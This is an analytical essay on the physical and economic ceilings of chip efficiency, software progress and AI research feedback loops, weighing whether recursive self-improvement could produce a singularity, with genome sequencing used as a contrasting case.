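Forethought takes its nearer limit for chips from an earlier Epoch study. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule the present kind of chip could ever perform. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all processors. They assumed 4-bit numbers, which need little energy and are precise enough for some AI work, and added up the cost of switching transistors and of charging the wires between them:

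energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, Q the energy per switch, C the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it takes up per volt), L the length of wire per switch and V the voltage. Each quantity has a range, since nobody knows how far engineers can push it:

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
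| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 joules | 10^-18 joules |
| Capacitance of the wire (C) | 20 picofarads per metre | 200 picofarads per metre |
| Wire per switch (L) | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

If every range is set to its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and obtained an average limit of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as much circuitry, so the limit at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performed 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 207, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, so one standard deviation either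 way gives a factor of roughly 40 to 1,000.

The energy efficiency of graphics chips had been doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, the 207-fold headroom above the H100 would last about 21 years, until the early 2040s.

This is a design limit that leaves out analogue chips, chips that compute inside their memory, connections that use light, and reversible logic. It also shows one of the warning signs from past estimates, because some inputs, such as the ratio of wire length to transistor spacing, come from current practice. But other choices make the estimate generous. It counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, while reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about thirty times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Control circuits add to the energy used. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only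 a third of them serve that purpose, that is still ten times as many as a simple multiplier needs.

Forethought's more distant limit, 6 orders of magnitude away, comes from Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought assumes about ten erasures per 8-bit operation. Eight are needed because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out, and the rest allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 in early 2025.

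Ten erasures is too few for an ordinary chip, which also erases nearly all its intermediate results. By Ho and colleagues' count, a 4-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors, so an 8-bit one would switch about 120. If each switch used Landauer's minimum energy, the limit would fall by one order of magnitude. Reliable switching in a conventional chip needs another 10 to 100 times as much energy, which leaves 3.4 to 4.4 of the original 6.5 orders of magnitude of headroom. A machine that reached Forethought's figure would have to recover energy and keep intermediate results, so it would already be partly reversible.

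As with sequencing, the energy limit is a poor guide to today's price. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023 and used around $3,000 of electricity in five years. Even if chips were free, computing could become only 11 times cheaper without better energy efficiency. Combined with the possible 207-fold gain in efficiency, the price could fall about 2,300-fold, or 3.4 orders of magnitude, at constant electricity prices and ignoring buildings and cooling. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that pace, the 2,300-fold fall would take about 19 years, close to the 21 years for energy efficiency.

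### How many chips the planet could run

Forethought bases its limit for chip production on how much energy could be available to the chips. AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks this share could rise a hundredfold. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to chips by 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude.

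Generating 3,000 times today's electricity with solar panels would require covering more than 40 percent of the planet, oceans included. This assumes that the world now generates about 3.4 terawatts on average, that the panels are 25 percent efficient, and that sunlight reaches the ground at around 185 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. If the 3,000 refers to all the energy people use, covering the entire planet wouldn't be enough. Panels on 1 percent of the land would generate about 20 times today's electricity. Combined with the hundredfold increase in AI's share, that leaves room for AI's electricity use to grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude, though building even that many panels would be unprecedented.

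| Source of gains | Forethought | With the more cautious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 9.7 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 2 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 3.3 |
| Total | 23 | 15 |

The cautious total still includes 7 orders of magnitude for learning better than the brain does, which is the midpoint of the interview guesses. The other 8 have better support because they rest on the brain as a working example and on engineering people already understand. The brain comparison could still be wrong by a few orders of magnitude in either direction.

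### Is the brain near a physical limit?

People also use the brain as an existence proof for hardware. It runs on about 20 watts, roughly half of which Cannell attributes to computation. If physics allowed the same computation on much less power, chips could keep improving long after they matched the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell argues that the brain is within an order of magnitude or so of that limit, and that conventional hardware could improve little after matching it.

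Cannell argues first that Landauer's minimum applies to a bit that is wrong almost half the time, so a reliable bit needs up to about 50 times as much energy. Second, synapses use analogue signals, and distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes around 100,000 charged particles. Third, Cannell assigns a minimum energy to every nanometre of wire a signal travels along.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes each part of the argument. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. Moving a bit also doesn't require erasing it, so a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

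The two sides' figures for one 8-bit multiplication account for nearly the whole disagreement. The energies are in electronvolts, each 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, and the brain performs 10^14 multiplications per second, as in Cannell's count:

| Minimum per multiplication | Minimum power for the brain | How far 10 watts is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 electronvolts (analogue) | 0.1 watts | 100 times |
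| 0.32 electronvolts (digital, at Landauer's limit) | 5 microwatts | 2 million times |

Cannell's wires raise the minimum power and bring the brain closer to his limit. The second row agrees with Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude.

Wires are the weakest part of Cannell's case. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader pointed out that an Ethernet cable sends 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. Counting traffic in both directions, that is 2 to 5 × 10^-21 joules per bit per nanometre, which is below Cannell's lowest figure of 10^-20. A physical minimum would have to hold for a thick cable as well as for a wire on a chip, even though they do different jobs.

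Cannell answered that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. With that qualification, his claim describes a design limit. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) reports that Riedel, a physicist, also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. Riedel noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, may be at or close to their physical limit. That could well be true, but we couldn't infer much from it about other ways to send a signal.

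The replies seem right about physics, but Cannell may still be right about the chips people know how to build. He puts graphics chips one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limit, not far from Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.3. These estimates support a headroom of about 2 orders of magnitude for present chip technology. Reversible or superconducting machines could go much further, but the dispute doesn't settle whether anyone will build them.

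AI would not be expensive even if the brain were already as energy-efficient as possible. Cannell estimates that about 1,000 graphics chips could hold a network the size of the brain and run 1,000 copies of it, using a kilowatt per copy. Each copy would use 100 times as much power as the brain, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost less than $900 a year. Cannell grants that the extra energy use hardly matters, since human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use.

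### How fast software improves

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, 12 orders of magnitude of software headroom last 12 / log10(g) years.

| Yearly gain | Years for 12 orders of magnitude | Years for 9.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 40 | 32 |
| 3x | 25 | 20 |
| 6x | 15 | 12 |
| 10x | 12 | 10 |
| 60x | 7 | 5 |

Every rate in the table has some published support. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a 2024 estimate of 3x a year by Anson Ho and co-authors, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5x to 64x, and a 2025 estimate of 6x by Ho and others, with intervals from 2x to 50x for different families of models. The essay's own guess is 10x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, though its author admits that the number might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16x to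 60x for models from 2023 to 2025.

The usual method is to find the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given level of ability, and measure how fast that minimum falls. With few models, the result can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Many of the more elaborate statistical models assume that every company has equally good software at any given date. One critic calculated that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

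The high rates also include gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the larger model's own training. Distillation reproduces an existing ability with much less compute, but somebody has to train the larger model first. The 60x rate is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the leading developers are using up their headroom. A rate between 2x and 10x a year seems more reasonable for them, which would make 12 orders of magnitude last 12 to 40 years.

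Prices are no better as a substitute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year, but that figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers, which can lower prices by shrinking margins, as with genomes. It also covers running a model, not training one.

### The case for a nearby ceiling

Some people think language-model software has much less room left to improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the core training methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and a correction to how developers balanced model size against training data. Splitting models into specialised parts that don't all run at once gave a factor of 2 or 3. Five other well-known changes gave a combined factor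 of less than 1.5, and the paper allows another factor of 2 for everything else. The product is about 9, or roughly 30 percent a year. At that pace, 12 orders of magnitude would last more than a century, but the paper argues that such gains will run out long before then.

Some of the other gains have obvious ceilings. Engineers try to keep chips busy during training, but a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. They also store numbers with fewer bits, but can't use fewer than one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that software was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would improve about 16,000-fold in seven years. The author finds this unbelievable and suspects that the estimate counts some hardware gains twice.

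A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2, a 2019 model, but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000, roughly a 600-fold drop in seven years. Its author attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning methods, 2.5 to fitting the program to the chips and 8 to better training data, though these are rough guesses chosen to give the right product. By these estimates, everything except hardware improved a hundredfold, or about 1.9x a year, which is near the bottom of the published rates but well above 30 percent.

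The author acknowledges never having trained a language model, but the arithmetic is clear and the ceilings on chip use and number size are real. They apply to one way of building AI, though. A better learning method could need far fewer operations, and then it wouldn't matter that the chips were already busy. The author expects a successor to language models that would need very little compute to reach human-level ability. So even this argument for a nearby ceiling describes the limit of one design, which the author expects another design to pass, much as tandem solar cells passed the limit for silicon.

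A stronger objection is that software gains may depend on having more hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which both Epoch's essay and the sceptical post discuss, compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that figure is shaky because it extrapolates the results across at least five orders of magnitude. If it is even roughly right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from using a few old ideas at a larger scale.

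Forethought's sum would then be misleading, because software could not supply its 12 orders of magnitude without more chips. The evidence is mixed. Epoch's essay notes that AI systems improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. It predicts that compute will be a serious bottleneck but not an absolute one.

If progress depended entirely on hardware, it would reach the cautious limits fairly soon. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Better chips of the present kind and electricity generated on 1 percent of the land would allow about 5.3 more orders of magnitude, or some 13 years of growth at that rate. Forethought's own figures for chips and production on Earth add up to 11 orders of magnitude, or about 27 years.

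## What a near or distant ceiling implies for a singularity

At the pace of recent years, the headroom in computing and AI would last from about one decade to several. In a singularity-like outcome it would run out much sooner, because progress would keep speeding itself up. The argument that this could happen has three premises:

1. Feedback: each improvement in the technology helps with the work of improving it further.
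2. Returns: that help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.
3. Headroom: the ceiling is far enough away for the acceleration to show before progress stops.

The argument for a singularity fails if the ceiling is near, because a technology with room for only an eightfold improvement can't exceed that, however quickly it improves. Even with a distant ceiling, a singularity would also require feedback and returns, which could still be missing.

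### How headroom and acceleration combine

In Solomonoff's toy case, each doubling took half as long as the one before. A gentler version is more useful for comparing ceilings. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as its predecessor. The time for n doublings is then

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^(n−1) = 5 × (1 − 0.8^n) years

With three doublings of headroom, the episode lasts 2.4 years and the last doubling takes almost eight months. Performance rises eightfold, which is too small a gain to call a singularity. By comparison, the cost of a genome fell about 30-fold every two years between 2007 and 2011. With 40 doublings, the episode lasts just under five years and the last doubling takes about an hour and a half. The first ten doublings take about four and a half years, and the other thirty, which improve performance a billionfold, take about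 six months.

Economists express the strength of such returns as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much faster a technology improves when its level is 1 percent higher and all outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. If the yearly improvement rises by more than 1 percent, growth accelerates. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, growth slows. A factor of 0.8 per doubling corresponds to an elasticity of 1.32.

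| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Elasticity | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 2.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 2.7 years | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years | 40 years |
| 1.1 | 0.86 | 3.3 years | 443 years |

Someone who expects only three more doublings can ignore the strength of the feedback loop, because strong and weak loops give dates less than a year apart. With 40 doublings left, the same difference in elasticity changes the wait from five years to more than four centuries.

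### When returns fall near the ceiling

The factor can't stay at 0.8 all the way to the ceiling, because growth stops there. How much this matters depends on where the slowdown begins. One way to model the slowdown is to multiply the growth rate by the damping term of the logistic function, 1 − y/K, where y is performance and K is the ceiling. With 40 doublings of headroom, the damping adds only about two hours to the time it takes to reach half the ceiling. The growth rate peaks at about a quarter of the ceiling, when performance is doubling every 2.7 hours. With three doublings of headroom, the damping is noticeable from the start and removes nearly all the acceleration. The growth rate peaks at 7 percent above its initial value and then declines.

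Returns could also fall steadily along the whole path. If the factor rises by the same proportion at each step, from 0.8 at the first to 1.25 at the last, progress speeds up over the first half of the doublings and slows down over the second.

| Doublings of headroom | Total time, constant returns | Last doubling, constant returns | Total time, falling returns | Fastest doubling, falling returns |
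|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 years | 8 months | 2.8 years | 10 months |
| 10 | 4.5 years | 7 weeks | 7.3 years | 7 months |
| 20 | 4.9 years | 5 days | 10.6 years | 4 months |
| 40 | 5.0 years | 1.5 hours | 12.3 years | 39 days |

With falling returns, doubling times no longer become absurdly short, but a technology with 40 doublings left before its ceiling still improves a trillionfold in about twelve years, compared with 80 years at a steady doubling every two years.

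A minimum length for each cycle has a similar effect. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers two such bottlenecks: training an AI system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often requires a lot of computing power. If no doubling could take less than three months, 40 doublings would again take about twelve years, and growth would level off at sixteenfold a year. Eth and Davidson think that developers could work around both bottlenecks and that a runaway loop is still possible. With three doublings of headroom, a three-month minimum would make no difference, because no doubling would ever become that short.

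### Is human intelligence near the maximum?

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at all intellectual work. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examines the assumptions behind this claim. He identifies the crucial one as a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this holds, each generation of machines improves on the last by the same ratio or more. If generations take equally long, the result is ordinary exponential growth. For growth to accelerate beyond that, the designers also have to get faster, which Chalmers expects if they run on ever faster hardware.

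The thesis could fail if human intelligence is already close to the highest possible level. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others add that humans are the first species on Earth able to do science, and the first species to cross that threshold probably isn't far above it. If a less intelligent species could have built a technological civilisation, it would have had the chance to do so earlier.

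Both arguments seem strong, and the earlier comparison of animals and machines also suggested that a natural example is rarely at the ceiling. But the arguments show only that some room exists above human intelligence, and the model requires an estimate of whether that room is three doublings or forty. They also don't define a doubling of intelligence. Chalmers admits that the thesis may hold on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so this estimate depends on the choice of measure, as the sequencing estimate did.

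Chalmers considers diminishing returns a more serious obstacle than an upper limit. In his example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These gains compound to only about 21 percent, however many generations follow. Diminishing returns can therefore produce a ceiling that may be far below any physical limit.

Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. In his example, the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small compared with the gap in what they achieved, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The example is suggestive, but it compares people working at the same time on equally difficult problems, so it can't measure diminishing returns, which come from problems getting harder.

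### Extrapolated acceleration and extrapolated saturation

Ray Kurzweil's case relies more on extrapolation than on Good's mechanism. He extends the accelerating trend of Moore's law to technology in general and expects progress to become incomprehensibly rapid by 2045. That would require new technologies to keep replacing those that reach their limits, which past S-curves don't guarantee.

Theodore Modis extrapolates in the opposite direction and expects logistic saturation. The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve declines from the start, so anyone who fits one has already assumed that this rate never rises. The damped model above also produces an S-shaped curve that ends at a ceiling, but with enough headroom its growth rate rises several thousandfold on the way. Because both models predict eventual saturation, that prediction can't settle whether a runaway comes first. Modis's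 missing turning points are better evidence because they concern the acceleration itself.

Neither kind of extrapolation explains why progress should speed up or slow down. Good's argument at least gives a measurable cause, although the forecasts associated with it have a poor record. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 article that he later marked as obsolete. These failures are stronger evidence against the dates than against the mechanism, because both forecasts required human-level AI to arrive first.

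### The lesson from genomics

Genome sequencing has had both headroom and a fast trend without a runaway, so the two are not sufficient for one. By NHGRI's figures, the cost of a genome fell about 180,000-fold between 2001 and 2022, and sequencing's energy use is still at least twelve orders of magnitude above the physical limits. For four years the trend looked like the start of a runaway, as the time the cost took to halve dropped from 1.6 years to less than five months, but it then lengthened to 2.7 years.

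In 2010 the magazine Discover used sequencing to argue against predictions of a singularity, on the grounds that "acceleration alone isn't enough to build the future." It cited a chart on which the cost of sequencing fell much faster than Moore's law would predict. Genomics had progressed as far in a decade as computing had in more than half a century, but it had produced hardly any drugs or treatments. If such a steep trend had changed people's lives so little, the magazine argued, the much slower trend in computing was no basis for predicting a transformation by 2045.

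In *The Genome Question* (2012), the computer scientist Bud Mishra described what was holding medicine back. The cost of sequencing a base was halving about every five months, while the cost of storing a byte was halving every fourteen. If both rates had lasted four years, storage would have become about 70 times more expensive relative to sequencing. The new machines also made more errors than the old ones, and software struggled to put their short reads in order. Laboratory staff and programmers spent so much time moving and storing data that they had less left to interpret it.

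These obstacles explain why cheap sequencing didn't transform medicine, but not why progress in sequencing itself never became self-reinforcing. That is simply because a cheaper genome does very little to help engineers build a better sequencer. Chemists can sequence the variants of an enzyme when they look for a better one, and a supplier can spend its revenue on development. But engineers still have to design the optics, chips and reagents, and lower prices don't always bring in more revenue.

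Discover's argument is therefore convincing against Kurzweil, who infers a transformation from the steepness of a trend. It is much weaker against Good, whose argument was about machines that do research. Unlike sequencing research, which produces machines that read DNA, AI research produces systems that can take over some of the work of AI research. Chalmers makes the distinction in general terms. A capacity is self-amplifying if having more of it makes it possible to create systems with even more. Programming ability could be one such capacity. Most of the capacities people care about are not self-amplifying, and they can explode only to the extent that they depend on one that is.

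Rapid progress is also poor evidence that a loop exists. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development with a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In the model, progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone can see an acceleration. Sequencing probably had a very low number during its rapid progress from 2007 to 2011, because the spurt came from a switch to new machines and ended when the switch was complete.

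### How strong the loop is in AI research

AI research has a feedback loop, but the loop may be too weak to produce a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity of improvement with respect to the existing technology is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more researchers. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also find this elasticity below 1 when only people do the research. It is unclear whether AI systems can contribute enough to make up the difference.

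Better algorithms lead to more capable models, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues obtain the strength of this loop by multiplying three quantities, and growth accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1.
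2. The gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
3. The gain in research effort from more capable models, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

With the first two estimates, the loop is strong enough if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough check using two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. At the time of the older model, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. By 2026, Anthropic's own engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. Since 1.09^16 is about 4, the reported gain is about 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent needed.

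Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only people's work, and research effort includes the computing power for experiments, which better models don't increase directly. On the other hand, the threshold of 15 percent depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates range from about 2x to 10x a year. Keeping the growth of research effort at threefold a year and changing only that estimate gives the following thresholds:

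| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort each ECI point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

At 6x a year, the reported 9 percent would roughly meet the threshold, and at 10x it would exceed it. But technical workers in a separate survey reported productivity gains of only 1.4x to 2x, or 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points, which is below the threshold in every row. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

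The loop was therefore probably too weak in 2026, but not by orders of magnitude. With the original estimates, a fourfold productivity gain gives the loop just over half the strength it needs.

An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, which is above the 15 percent threshold. Some evidence suggests that the contribution is growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. Anthropic is assessing its own product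 in both cases, but an increase is plausible.

Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible because fully automated AI development can still have diminishing returns, which Good overlooked when he wrote "unquestionably".

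Two of the economists who made the calculation call it very loose in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their view seems fair, because different values within the published range lead to opposite conclusions.

### Low ceilings inside a high one

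A technology with a lot of headroom can contain parts that have very little. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that uses half the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If AI is good at improving kernels but not at inventing new training methods, it will speed up progress until the kernels are close to their limit, and then the training methods will limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary "growth spurts" are likely. From the outside, a spurt could look just like the start of runaway progress, as the one in sequencing did.

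Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that quickly pick the low-hanging apples, while the rest still need people. A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives some idea of how hard the remaining gains are. The Decoder reports that participants made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A 33-fold gain is equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1 percent, or about 5,600 hours of work. When METR let six AI models continue from near the end of that record, with up to $10,000 each, they made only small contributions. People had already found the easy gains by then, so the test doesn't show much about what the models could have found at the beginning. It does suggest that they couldn't yet carry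 on alone where people found progress hard.

Experiments may be a tighter bottleneck than ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model, and the rest for final training runs. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips. More capable AI can earn money to buy more chips, which creates a second feedback loop through the economy, but this loop is slower because it requires building factories, data centres and power plants.

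It also gives outsiders a chance to intervene. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the most likely obstacle to a singularity was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, developers cancelled $85 billion of American data centre projects over three years, and local opposition stopped at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. The cancelled projects are small next to the industry's total spending, but such delays matter more when each step depends on the last.

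### From better AI to other technologies

Even if AI improved at a runaway pace, most other technologies might stay about as far from their ceilings as they are now for some time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses a prediction by Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, that a civilisation of superhuman AIs could develop nanotechnology or spacecraft approaching the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automated AI research would make AI much better very quickly, but objects that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the other technologies are to build.

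Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies of it exist, and estimating the time or resources required. Such estimates can succeed before the technology exists. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI concedes that it chose its examples from successful ones. The only public attempt it knows of that includes explicit assumptions about AI is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which could double in size within weeks if robot labour were abundant. If that is right, the slower loop through factories and power plants might soon speed up.

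Suppose AI and robots did all the work of ordering a clinical genome test, taking the sample, running the machine and interpreting the result, at no cost. That would remove about $259 of the $474 total, lowering the price by a factor of 2.2, or just over one halving. The remaining $215 pays for kits, reagents, the machine, computing and storage. Lowering it much further would take better chemistry or a new way to read DNA, and a large number of AI researchers could help most there. They could design experiments faster than people do and run many at once, but they would still have to wait for the reactions to finish.
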